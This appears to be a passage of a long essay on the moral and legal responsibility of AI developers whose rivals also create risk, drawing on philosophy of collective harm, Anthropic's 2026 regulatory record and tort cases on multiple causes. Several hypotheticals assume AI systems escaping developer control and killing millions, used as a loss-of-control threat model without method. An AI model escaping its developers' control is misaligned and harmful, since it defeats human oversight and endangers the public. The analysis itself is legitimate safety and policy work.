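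Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, illustrates the distinction with two examples. In the first, which she adapts from Parfit, ten thousand people each have a pint of water they could pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man a ten-thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. Nefsky thinks adding a pint can still make progress towards relieving the men's thirst, as long as the result depends on how many people contribute.

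In the second example, two starving hikers find a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by has five dollars, another has ten, and a third has only a quarter. The first two can buy three bars together. Adding the quarter would raise the total from $15 to $15.25, which still buys only three. The quarter also wouldn't buy the hikers an extra bar if only one of the others gave money, or if neither did.

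Nefsky also separates open cases from closed ones. The desert case is open as long as the men's relief depends on what people do. It would be closed if a perfectly reliable machine were going to fill the cart anyway. She thinks people have additional or stronger reasons to contribute in an open case.

Whether a developer's restraint can help depends on the outcome in question. If anyone can already download nine equally dangerous models, a tenth developer may be unable to help prevent the misuse they make possible. But a developer that keeps its safeguards now may help bring about proper safeguards on the industry's next, more capable models, because that outcome is still open. Nefsky's account doesn't measure how much a contribution helps, however, so the help is hard to weigh against lost revenue, and a developer could agree that restraint would help a little and still decide that it costs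 too much.

### A developer that adds a small independent risk

Suppose one developer's system has a 0.1% yearly chance of escaping control and killing ten million people. Nine rivals each have an independent 1% yearly chance of causing the same disaster, which can happen only once. The developer raises the total yearly risk from 8.65% to 8.74%. It is responsible for only about a hundredth of the total, but it adds about 9,100 expected deaths a year.

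One can object to that without a theory of group wrongdoing. If the developer were alone in the industry, it would add 10,000 expected deaths, so having nine dangerous rivals reduces its contribution by less than a tenth. Kagan observes that if each person has a fixed chance of triggering a harm regardless of what others do, the number of other people is irrelevant. Here the number of rivals is almost irrelevant, and it would be completely irrelevant if the disaster could happen more than once.

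Budolfson's objection doesn't excuse this developer either. A buffer can absorb one more T-shirt sale because production changes only when sales pass a certain level, but one escaped system can do harm even if no others escape. "Someone else will do it" is also no defence, because this developer's system could still cause a disaster in years when its rivals' systems don't.

The developer could still argue that its model's benefits are worth more than 9,100 lives a year. But if it leaves out the harm that would have happened without its model, it also has to leave out the benefits that customers would have got from other models. The remaining benefits would be small if rivals already sell models that do much the same work.

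### A developer whose model is truly redundant

Now suppose that attackers have a 1% chance each year of causing the disaster if they can get at least one poorly guarded model, and that having more models doesn't improve their chances. Nine such models are available, and the attackers know about all of them and can switch freely between them. A tenth developer then releases an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards.

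| Case | Expected deaths per year if it were the only developer | Expected deaths per year it adds to its nine rivals' total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% independent risk; rivals at 1% each | 10,000 | 9,135 |
| 50% independent risk; rivals at 50% each | 5,000,000 | 9,766 |
| Fully redundant model | 100,000 | 0 |

In the last row, expected value gives the developer no reason to hold back. Kagan accepts the equivalent conclusion about buying chickens. Suppose a shopper knows for certain that the butcher will sell exactly 66 other chickens that day. Buying the 67th will not change the butcher's order, so a consequentialist has no objection unless the purchase encourages other people to eat chicken. In such a case, "it makes no difference" is true and is a serious defence against the charge of making things worse.

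The middle row shows the danger of relying on that defence too readily. A developer with a 50% chance of causing a disaster adds about as many expected deaths as the careful developer in the first row, because its nine rivals are so dangerous that a disaster is almost certain without it. Yet it is hard to believe the two have behaved almost equally well. Parfit could explain the difference by what the ten reckless developers do together, which a calculation of one developer's added harm leaves out.

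Philosophers disagree about whether a fully redundant act can be wrong. Parfit's verdict on the two shooters suggests that it can. Tiefensee, in *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference*, defends a similar conclusion using J. L. Mackie's theory of causes. On that theory, a redundant act can still be a cause, because a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that is enough to produce the effect, even if another set would also have produced it.

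Nefsky treats this as a separate problem from that of the thirsty men. Her example is Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist who is offered a job in weapons research. If he refuses, someone else will do the work, perhaps with more enthusiasm. Many people think George has a strong moral reason to refuse, but the reason can't be that refusing would prevent the research. Nefsky leaves open what the reason is.

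She does argue that adding to the cause of a harm is not enough to make someone take part in it. Suppose two villains open a canal's locks to drown a man, and a rescuer jumps in to save him. The rescuer's body raises the water very slightly, but nobody would say that the rescuer had joined in the drowning. A developer with a redundant model cannot claim to be in the same position, because the rescuer's effect on the water could never drown anyone, while the tenth model would be enough for the attack if the other nine disappeared. If attackers choose that model, its developer will have supplied the means of a mass killing, even though another company would otherwise have done so. This does not settle whether the developer would be complicit, or what its fair share of restraint would be.

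The defence also requires the developer to know that its model is redundant. Kagan's shopper had perfect information about the day's sales, which Kagan points out is unusual. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that its model adds nothing, but the model would raise the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points if the developer is wrong. The expected harm is 5% × 0.1% × ten million deaths, or 500 deaths a year. To bring that below one death a year, the developer would have to be more than 99.99% sure that its model adds nothing.

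## What a developer owes when others do not hold back

If several models have the same dangerous capability and an attacker uses one of them to kill people, its developer can say that a rival's model would have worked just as well. Many people would still hold the developer accountable, and some philosophers have tried to explain why without assuming that the developer changed the outcome. Others have asked what one party should do when the rest will not do their part, as a careful developer in a race has to decide.

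### Taking part in what others do

In February 1945 more than a thousand Allied bombers attacked Dresden and started a firestorm that killed about 25,000 people. Many crews bombed a city that was already burning, so almost no airman changed the outcome much on his own. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that each airman is still accountable for the deaths, because people who intentionally take part in what a group does must answer for the harm the group causes, regardless of how much difference they made themselves.

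Kutz holds that taking part in a harm requires a participatory intention, which means acting in order to do one's part in something the group is doing together. A navigator on a bombing raid has this intention even if he never touches a bomb and hates the raid. Knowing about the harm is not enough, so a farmer who sees the bombers pass overhead and guesses where they are going is not taking part.

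This account works well inside one company. Engineers train a model, managers schedule its release and lawyers approve it, all intending to help put it on the market. If the company knowingly releases something dangerous, none of them can say that their job was too small to matter.

The argument from complicity in a joint project applies less well to rivals. Two chess players compete but still intend to play a game together, whereas AI companies don't intend to race together, and each would be glad if its rivals disappeared. They may still share narrower projects. For example, if five companies campaign jointly against a safety law and defeat it, each is complicit in the defeat, even if the other four would have won without its help.

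Kutz accepts that many harms, such as air pollution, come from people who are not acting as a group. He holds these people accountable on weaker grounds, such as their shared way of life and what their conduct shows about their attitude to the victims. Ten developers with redundant models are more like ten motorists than ten bomber crews, because they are not acting together. They fit more easily into Parfit's groups, whose members need no common purpose.

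### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named a related difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands*. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed, what they knew and how free they were to refuse. He rejected blaming only the person at the top, because subordinates also make choices, and blaming everyone equally, or "the system", because those choices differ so much. Officials are still responsible for what they did even if someone else would have done the same thing.

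Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) applied the problem to computing. One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between 1985 and 1987. The software had errors, the manufacturer had left out hardware safety locks that earlier machines had, and operators saw error messages they could not interpret. Nissenbaum warned that if nobody's part in such an accident meets the usual standard for blame, people may conclude that nobody is accountable, which leaves nobody with much reason to prevent the next one.

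An experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) suggests how strong this effect can be. Students talked over an intercom from separate rooms, and each heard another participant apparently have a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

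The harm this does depends on how many people have to act. If five listeners each had an independent 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help would be 84%, about the same as when one person listens alone. But if the victim needed all five to help, the chance would be 0.3%. Preventing AI systems from escaping is more like the second case, since every developer has to contain its own. Unlike the students in the experiment, though, companies have lawyers and regulators to remind them of their duties.

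When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. This "problem of many hands" arises both within each AI developer and across the industry. Anthropic's policy partly addresses it within the company by naming the people who must approve a Risk Report. But those people are responsible only for Anthropic's models, and no one at any company is responsible for the total risk from all developers.

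This kind of responsibility does not shrink when more people share it. If two guards both sleep through a burglary, each has failed completely at the job, and neither is less at fault because the other slept too. A Shapley share can divide a bill for damages, because the parts of a bill have to add up to the total, but fault is not divided that way.

### Fair shares and other people's slack

As an invented example, suppose four developers each now pose a 1% risk a year, and the public would tolerate a total of 2%. A fair division might ask each developer to halve its risk, but three refuse. The table adds the risks together, which is accurate enough when they are this small.

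| What the developers do | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody cuts its risk | 4% |
| One halves its risk and three refuse | 3.5% |
| One withdraws completely and three refuse | 3% |
| All four halve their risk | 2% |

The fourth developer can't reach 2% by itself, even if it closes. It has to decide whether to do its half, do more because the others are doing nothing, or do nothing too.

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Liam Murphy (2000) defends the first choice, arguing that when people share a duty to help others, nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone complied. One person's refusal neither increases nor reduces what the rest owe, so on his view, a developer isn't excused for dropping a safeguard just because its rivals have dropped theirs.

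Murphy's critics think people must often do more than their fair share when others don't do theirs. In one example, two children are drowning and two bystanders could each save both. One bystander walks away. The other saves one child and leaves the second, having done a fair share. Murphy accepts that his principle doesn't strictly require the second rescue, though he would think badly of someone who refused it. Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that a person's duty to save a drowning child is no weaker because others are standing by. Anja Karnein (2014), in *Putting Fairness in Its Place*, adds that the rescuer's complaint about unfairness is against the person who walked away, since the child has done nothing to deserve the consequences.

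Murphy's limit applies to the size of the sacrifice rather than to the act. This matters for AI because the same act can require a much larger sacrifice when a company does it alone. In Gan's model of the race, every lab is better off if all slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone loses about a fifth of its expected payoff. Murphy's limit might therefore excuse a company from slowing down alone, but not from keeping safeguards that require about the same sacrifice whether or not others keep them.

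The limit also covers only duties to help people, not the duty to avoid harming them. A driver can't defend speeding past a school by saying it would be unfair to slow down when other drivers won't. A developer whose own system might escape is creating a danger, much like the driver, so it can't easily rely on Murphy's limit. The limit is more useful to a developer asked to spend money on reducing dangers that other companies created.

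How much a developer achieves by doing its fair share depends on the kind of harm. In the table, the developer that halves its risk lowers the total by half a percentage point whatever the others do, a pattern that fits loss of control. If misusers can switch freely between developers, the same effort might achieve nothing until every company joins in. Elizabeth Cripps's *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013) describes two duties a person may have when no fair collective scheme exists: a "mimicking" duty to do what such a scheme would ask of them, and a "promotional" duty to work to bring one about. When restraint by one company is useless, the promotional duty has a much stronger claim.

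### The duty to seek collective action

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) reaches a similar conclusion in *It's Not My Fault*, an essay about driving a gas-guzzling car just for fun. He admits that the drive seems wrong to him. But he considers many moral principles, covering harm, risk, character and what would happen if everyone did the same, and finds none that clearly forbids it. He argues that climate change will be just as bad if he stays at home, but that governments have a duty to prevent it and citizens should press them to do so. He thinks it is better to enjoy the drive while campaigning to make it illegal than to give up the drive and leave the law alone.

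The first half of this applies to few AI developers. Releasing a frontier model is a much larger act than taking a Sunday drive, and a system with its own chance of escaping adds a real risk. Only a developer whose model is nearly redundant is in the driver's position.

Sinnott-Armstrong's demand for political action fits AI developers better than it fits drivers. One citizen's letter to a politician usually changes as little as one drive, so it is unclear why he demands the letter but excuses the drive. A leading AI company can brief lawmakers, draft bills and publish evidence that nobody else has. These efforts may well affect the outcome, so even someone who judges acts only by whether they make a difference should think the company ought to try.

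Marion Hourdequin (2010), in *Climate, Collective Action and Individual Ethical Obligations*, objects to separating the two duties so sharply. She argues that people committed to a collective solution should, as a matter of integrity, act consistently with it themselves. Companies also have a practical reason to do so, because lawmakers may doubt that a safeguard is affordable if the company recommending it hasn't adopted it.

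In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2026), says he has no confident answer on whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances". If so, a company that justifies going ahead by citing the race would owe more effort to end the race than a company that denies there is any danger.

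### What developers have done about regulation

Anthropic has promised to encourage regulation when it relies on its small share of the risk, and its record since 2025 is mixed. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, set out the favourable side in an October 2026 post, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei writes that the company played a key role in SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI safety law, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, at a time when regulation was unpopular. He also publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws without a federal law to replace them.

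The evidence on the other side is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and *Politico* published on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress that July. Both would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk, but Anthropic's draft set no standards for the evaluators, who could certify themselves.

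Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI and stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

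Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research, but that it arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the company's ideas on slowing development were too new to put into legal language.

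Those ideas came from Amodei himself. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had called for slower progress in three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

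At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei now wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed weakening existing liability for harm. These positions are much closer than the October draft to what a duty to seek collective action would require. They came after six weeks of public criticism, so it is hard to know what Anthropic would have settled for if nobody had leaked the draft.

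OpenAI has likewise asked for common rules while using the race to argue against some regulation. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite proposals in which OpenAI told the US government that certain rules, such as those on copyrighted material, would hurt the country's chances against China. Copyright has little to do with catastrophic risk, but a company could make the same argument against almost any rule that slows it down.

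Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reports that in June 2026 both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown. In the same fortnight, both released new flagship models and filed to sell public shares. Sinnott-Armstrong's driver similarly supports a climate law but still goes for a Sunday drive, and Sinnott-Armstrong would not call that wrong in itself. The comparison no longer holds if the companies' releases make a slowdown harder to achieve, because a Sunday drive does not make a climate law harder to pass.

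### The argument for staying in the race

The best-known defence of a careful developer is that the world is safer with it in the race than without it. Amodei writes that he helped found Anthropic on the belief that a company acting responsibly could make AI as a whole less dangerous than it would otherwise be. He calls the intended mechanism a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry.

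Competition for staff also gives other developers a reason to adopt responsible practices. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

The argument needs the improvement in rivals' safety to outweigh both the company's own risk and any extra risk from faster competition. If there are n rivals, the total falls only if:

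n × (s − f) > r

Here r is the risk from the careful company's own models, s is how much its example lowers each rival's risk, and f is how much its presence raises each rival's risk by speeding up the race. Suppose three rivals would each have a 1% risk without the company, r is 0.3%, and s is 0.2 percentage points. If f is 0.05 points, the total risk falls from 3% to 2.85%. If f is 0.15 points, the total rises to 3.15%. In both cases the company's own risk is about a third of each rival's.

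Nobody has measured s or f. The White House Accord is some evidence for s, because it advocated steps similar to Anthropic's commitment on evaluators about two weeks after the company made it. But the break-in at Hugging Face had given everyone another reason to want outside scrutiny. Anthropic has also accepted real losses. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account of holding back the company's Mythos models from general release from February to June 2026 while it strengthened their cyber safeguards. He thinks this probably lost the company much of a lead of several months.

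The same episode suggests that rivals would have continued without Anthropic. By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. But rivals may also have moved faster because Anthropic was ahead, and the episode isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Amodei accepts that f is above zero. He writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that the race to the top works better for the leading company but still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. His argument therefore supports staying near the frontier much better than it supports pushing the frontier forward. Anthropic's earlier comment that "you can't do safety from second place" is on Calvin's list of criticisms that Amodei agreed the company could have handled better.

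### Replies and the November 2026 statement

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's example pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. If the industry's best practices are still far from adequate, as he believes, the improvement does not justify the added push towards superintelligence. His objection is strongest for loss of control, where the risk may still be very large after being halved. He is more positive about the recruitment effect, though he suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly because they want the job.

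A careful company's presence may also be part of the reason its rivals race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point mainly about countries. It is harder to apply to one company with several competitors, because any of them might see the company's restraint as an opportunity. Even so, a company can't consistently claim great influence over its rivals' safety while assuming it has no effect on their speed.

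Loosening commitments can also intensify the race through a vicious cycle. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, weaker commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments further.

The same non-profit organised a public attack on Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

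The signatories disagree about nearly everything else. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, lists safety researchers and open-source advocates alongside accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. They are very unlikely to have agreed on whether the world would be safer without Anthropic, and the statement doesn't estimate this. It challenges the company's claim to deserve trust. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

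Karpf had made a similar objection in September. He doubts that the company that is winning should decide how fast the industry goes, even if Amodei, who runs it, is genuinely concerned.

Amodei's essay of 30 November answers much of the statement, though he did not present it as a reply. On self-improving AI, he proposed a legal waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version. Parekh (2026) reports in the online newsletter *AI* that the company will wait 14 days, compared with the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Its voluntary 14-day wait is less than a quarter of what he thinks everyone should do, though it is more than the law now requires of anyone.

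He had already defended the weaker pledges in October, saying the company needed flexibility. He responded to the criticism about lobbying with the new set of principles, which a critic can read either as a correction or as proof that the criticism was deserved.

The dispute also affects whether the argument for staying is sound. Anthropic's influence on its rivals depends partly on recruits and customers who believe it is unusually responsible. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. If fewer safety-minded people want to work there, s may fall while r and f stay the same.

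Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is the wrong test for this argument, because a company could be right that safe AI is possible and still be raising the total risk by staying in the race.

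## How the law treats harm with several possible causes

Judges have to decide whether an injured person gets compensated, even if philosophers leave open whether a redundant contribution is wrong. Hunters, drug makers, employers and polluters have all made the small-share argument in court. Courts have often refused to let every contributor escape liability, but they have disagreed about how much each should pay.

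### The but-for test

In an ordinary injury case, the claimant has to prove that the defendant acted wrongfully and that the harm would not have happened but for the wrongful act. Lawyers call the second requirement the but-for test. The UK Supreme Court explained in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) that, under English law, the claimant must prove this second requirement on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not.

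Under the but-for test, an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. This amounts to checking the act's last-in contribution after the event, and it fails in the same way when causes are redundant. Suppose two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so on a strict but-for test neither person caused the loss. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, report that a few courts insist on the strict test in such cases, while many look for a way around it.

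The test can also clear every defendant when nobody can trace the cause. Suppose an attacker used a model from one of ten developers, each equally likely to have supplied it. The victim must show that a given developer more likely than not supplied the model, but the chance for each is only 10%. The victim would lose against all ten, even though one of them supplied it.

### Two hunters and two hundred drug makers

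In November 1945 Charles Summers went quail hunting in California with two other men. A bird flew up between them, and both companions fired towards Summers from 75 yards away. One pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, and nobody could tell which of the two guns had caused it.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had fired carelessly, and Summers could not prove which of them had injured him. The Supreme Court of California thought it unfair to deny him a remedy for that reason, and it required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole loss, and the court left them to divide it between themselves.

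Each of the two hunters had about an even chance of being the culprit. Judith Sindell's case was harder. Her mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone sold to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell blamed the drug for a tumour she later developed. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and a generation later she could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. Only five companies were before the court on appeal.

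In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California refused to apply the hunters' rule unchanged because the company responsible might not be among the five being sued. It also rejected the claim that the companies had acted together. They had copied one another's testing and marketing, but the court considered that common practice in any industry. AI developers that merely imitate each other's safety policies could make the same defence.

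Instead, by four votes to three, the court measured responsibility by market share. If Sindell sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved it could not have made the pills her mother took. Across many victims, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay even though it had probably played no part in the injury.

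Market share worked as a measure of the danger each company created because every company sold the same drug, so a company with a tenth of the sales had created about a tenth of the danger. AI models differ in both ability and safeguards. In the earlier example, nine careful firms each had a 1% risk of causing a disaster and one careless firm had a 50% risk. If a disaster occurred that nobody could trace, and the ten firms had equal sales, each would pay 10% of the damages under a market-share rule. If damages were instead divided in proportion to the risk each firm created, the careless firm would pay about 85% and each of the others about 1.7%.

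Sindell had also argued for industry-wide liability, which came from a 1972 federal case about children injured by blasting caps. Six manufacturers made up almost the whole American industry and had left some safety work to their trade association, so the judge thought they might jointly control the risk. The California court would not extend this to 200 drug makers, partly because the government already controlled how they tested and labelled their products. The frontier AI industry looks more like the blasting cap industry, because it has few producers and is regulated more lightly than drugs. A claimant would still have to show that the developers had handed some of their safety decisions to a joint body.

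### Asbestos and several employers

Mesothelioma is a fatal cancer that almost always comes from breathing asbestos fibres, usually decades earlier. More exposure makes the disease more likely, but when several employers exposed a worker, doctors cannot tell whose dust started it. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed three such workers' claims against any employer whose wrongful exposure had materially increased the risk.

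One of the judges, Lord Bingham, pointed out that under the ordinary test an employer could escape every mesothelioma claim by hiring only people whom others had already exposed to asbestos. A developer asks for much the same immunity if it releases a dangerous model after nine rivals have done so and cites their models as its excuse.

*Fairchild* did not settle how much each employer should pay. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the UK House of Lords decided that each should pay in proportion to its share of the risk. It reasoned that an employer that has caused a disease should pay for all of it, but these employers had only possibly caused it. Lord Hoffmann compared them to people buying raffle tickets, who are more likely to win with a whole book than with one ticket.

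This was fairer to the employers, but it left victims without the shares owed by employers that had gone out of business. In one of the three cases the court heard together, two insolvent companies accounted for 83.22% of a man's exposure, so his family could have recovered only about a sixth of the damages. Within months Parliament reversed the result for mesothelioma by making every responsible employer liable for the whole loss, with a right to seek contributions from the others.

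The later *Sienkiewicz* case applied this rule to a small increase in risk. Enid Costello had breathed small amounts of asbestos at a factory, which raised her risk by 18%, from the 24 cases per million she faced from ordinary air to about 28. The trial judge dismissed the claim because the factory would have had to double her risk to be the probable cause. The UK Supreme Court held the factory's owner liable for the full damages.

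The table applies the three approaches to a hypothetical case. A victim has lost $10 million, ten developers are equally likely to have supplied the model that caused the harm, and two of them are insolvent.

| Rule | What a solvent developer may have to pay | What the victim recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary but-for test | Nothing | Nothing |
| Full liability for each (*Summers*; Parliament's mesothelioma rule) | Up to $10 million, then contributions from the others | $10 million |
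| Liability by share (*Sindell*; *Barker*) | $1 million | $8 million |

In *Barker*, the UK House of Lords limited the asbestos exception to cases where the other possible causes work in the same way as the defendant's. In an earlier case, a hospital's mistake was one of five quite different possible causes of a premature baby's blindness, and the House of Lords refused to treat the risk added by the mistake as proof that it had caused the blindness. Ten chatbots that give the same laboratory advice might well count as one kind of cause, but a chatbot and a corrupt virologist might not.

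### A necessary element of a sufficient set

GovAI's paper on comparing risk with competitors also uses an asbestos example. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who has been employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma. Each mine's operator could say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine. The difficulty in this example is redundancy, since everyone knows what happened, whereas the difficulty in real mesothelioma cases is not knowing whose dust did the harm.

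The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a test for this situation from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. As in Mackie's theory of causes, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Lawyers shorten this to the NESS test. For the first mine, it works as follows:

1. Choose a set of things that actually happened and were together enough to cause the disease, such as exposure at the first and second mines.
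2. Remove the first mine from the set. Exposure at the second mine alone is not enough.
3. The first mine was therefore necessary for that set to be sufficient, so it was a cause.

The same reasoning applies to each of the other four mines, so all five are causes, even though the worker would still have fallen ill if any three had taken proper precautions. Williams and colleagues expect that courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable.

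The test also covers contributions far too small to do the harm alone. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), 26 mills had each put a trivial amount of sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made a landowner's property useless. The New York court concluded, "No one defendant caused that injury. All of the defendants did cause ..." If it took, say, 15 mills' sewage to ruin the creek, each mill was a necessary part of a group, made up of itself and 14 others, that was enough to cause the harm.

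*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) objects that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined. This matters when one cause produces the harm before another can. Wright and Puppe give the example of someone who drinks a lethal poison but dies from an axe blow before the poison takes effect. On their account, a set of conditions is sufficient only if every step from it to the result took place. The poisoning was never completed, so only the axe blow was a cause.

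Even with that repair, a court can't use the test if it doesn't know what happened. The test also doesn't determine how much each defendant should pay. The US Supreme Court faced that question in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), where one man had possessed two images of a woman's childhood abuse that thousands of people had viewed. She sought nearly $3.4 million from him. The court held that he owed an amount that reflected his part in her loss, which meant more than a token sum but less than the whole. It gave trial judges some factors to weigh but no formula.

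### Climate cases

Most injury claims begin after someone has been hurt. In climate cases, claimants have often asked courts to act before most of the harm occurs, and defendants have replied that their share of emissions is too small to matter.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), several states challenged the US Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency argued that its refusal contributed too little to climate change for the states to sue. The US Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, ruling that the states could sue even if regulation would only slightly reduce the problem. It also considered American transport's share of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, more than 6%, to be meaningful. The court held that the agency had the power to regulate these gases and had given inadequate reasons for not doing so. It did not decide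 whether the agency had to regulate them, or whether any polluter owed damages.

The Netherlands produces about 0.5% of world emissions. In the *Urgenda* case (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court nevertheless upheld an order that the state cut national emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges reasoned that every country is responsible for its own part, and that if a small share were a defence, nearly every country could use it. They left the choice of measures to politicians.

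In July 2025 the International Court of Justice took a similar view of states in general. In a non-binding advisory opinion, it said that an injured state can hold another state responsible for its own wrongful conduct even though many others contributed to the damage. The injured state must still show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrong and its loss. The court did not name any state as a wrongdoer or say how to divide the damages.

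Companies have done better in court than governments, but not because judges accepted that their shares were negligible. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions 45% by 2030, including those from customers burning its fuel. The Court of Appeal in The Hague overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a legal duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific consensus on the percentage cut that a single oil company must make. It added that Shell could comply by no longer reselling other producers' fuel, which other traders would then sell instead. Milieudefensie, the environmental group that brought the case, appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

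A German court came closer to making one company pay for its share. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, feared that a glacial lake would flood his home. He sued the energy company RWE for part of the cost of protection, in proportion to its share of historical emissions. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter can in principle owe such a payment, and that RWE's share of about 0.4% was not too small. He lost because experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%. The court therefore did not need to rule on whether RWE's emissions had contributed to the danger.

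Both company cases suggest that anyone who sued an AI developer to prevent a catastrophe would face difficulties. The argument about resale would also apply to misuse by people who can switch to another model, though not to the escape of a developer's own system. And a risk that seems intolerable for a whole society may be tiny for the person who brings the claim.

### A weapon made with help from several models

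Suppose an attacker makes a weapon with help from commercial AI models and the victims sue the developers. No settled body of law covers this, but older cases suggest how a court might reason.

In the simplest case, an attacker needed two models, perhaps one for the difficult science and another for the steps the first refused. The attack would have failed if either model had been unavailable, so each was a but-for cause of the harm. If both developers were at fault, a court could hold each liable for the whole loss under the usual rule for a single, indivisible injury.

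If the attacker used one model when nine others would have worked equally well, that model's developer could argue that it is not liable under the but-for test. This argument would fail under the NESS test, because the model was part of the process that actually produced the weapon. The nine unused models are like the poison, since nobody completed an attack with them. Their developers may have been just as careless, but they would not be liable to these victims.

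The developer could still invoke a separate limit on responsibility. Wright and Puppe explain that a defendant who caused a harm may escape liability if the harm would almost certainly have happened anyway, but only if nobody was legally responsible for the alternative cause. A public textbook with the same instructions might therefore help the developer's defence, but a rival's carelessly guarded model would not.

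When nobody can tell which model the attacker used, a court could follow *Summers* and shift the burden of proof to the developers, or follow *Fairchild* and relax the test for causation. AI companies are better placed than the DES makers to supply the missing evidence, because they can keep records of how people use their models. A rule that made each developer prove its model was not involved would encourage developers to keep these records. Developers of open-weight models, however, have no such records for copies that people run themselves.

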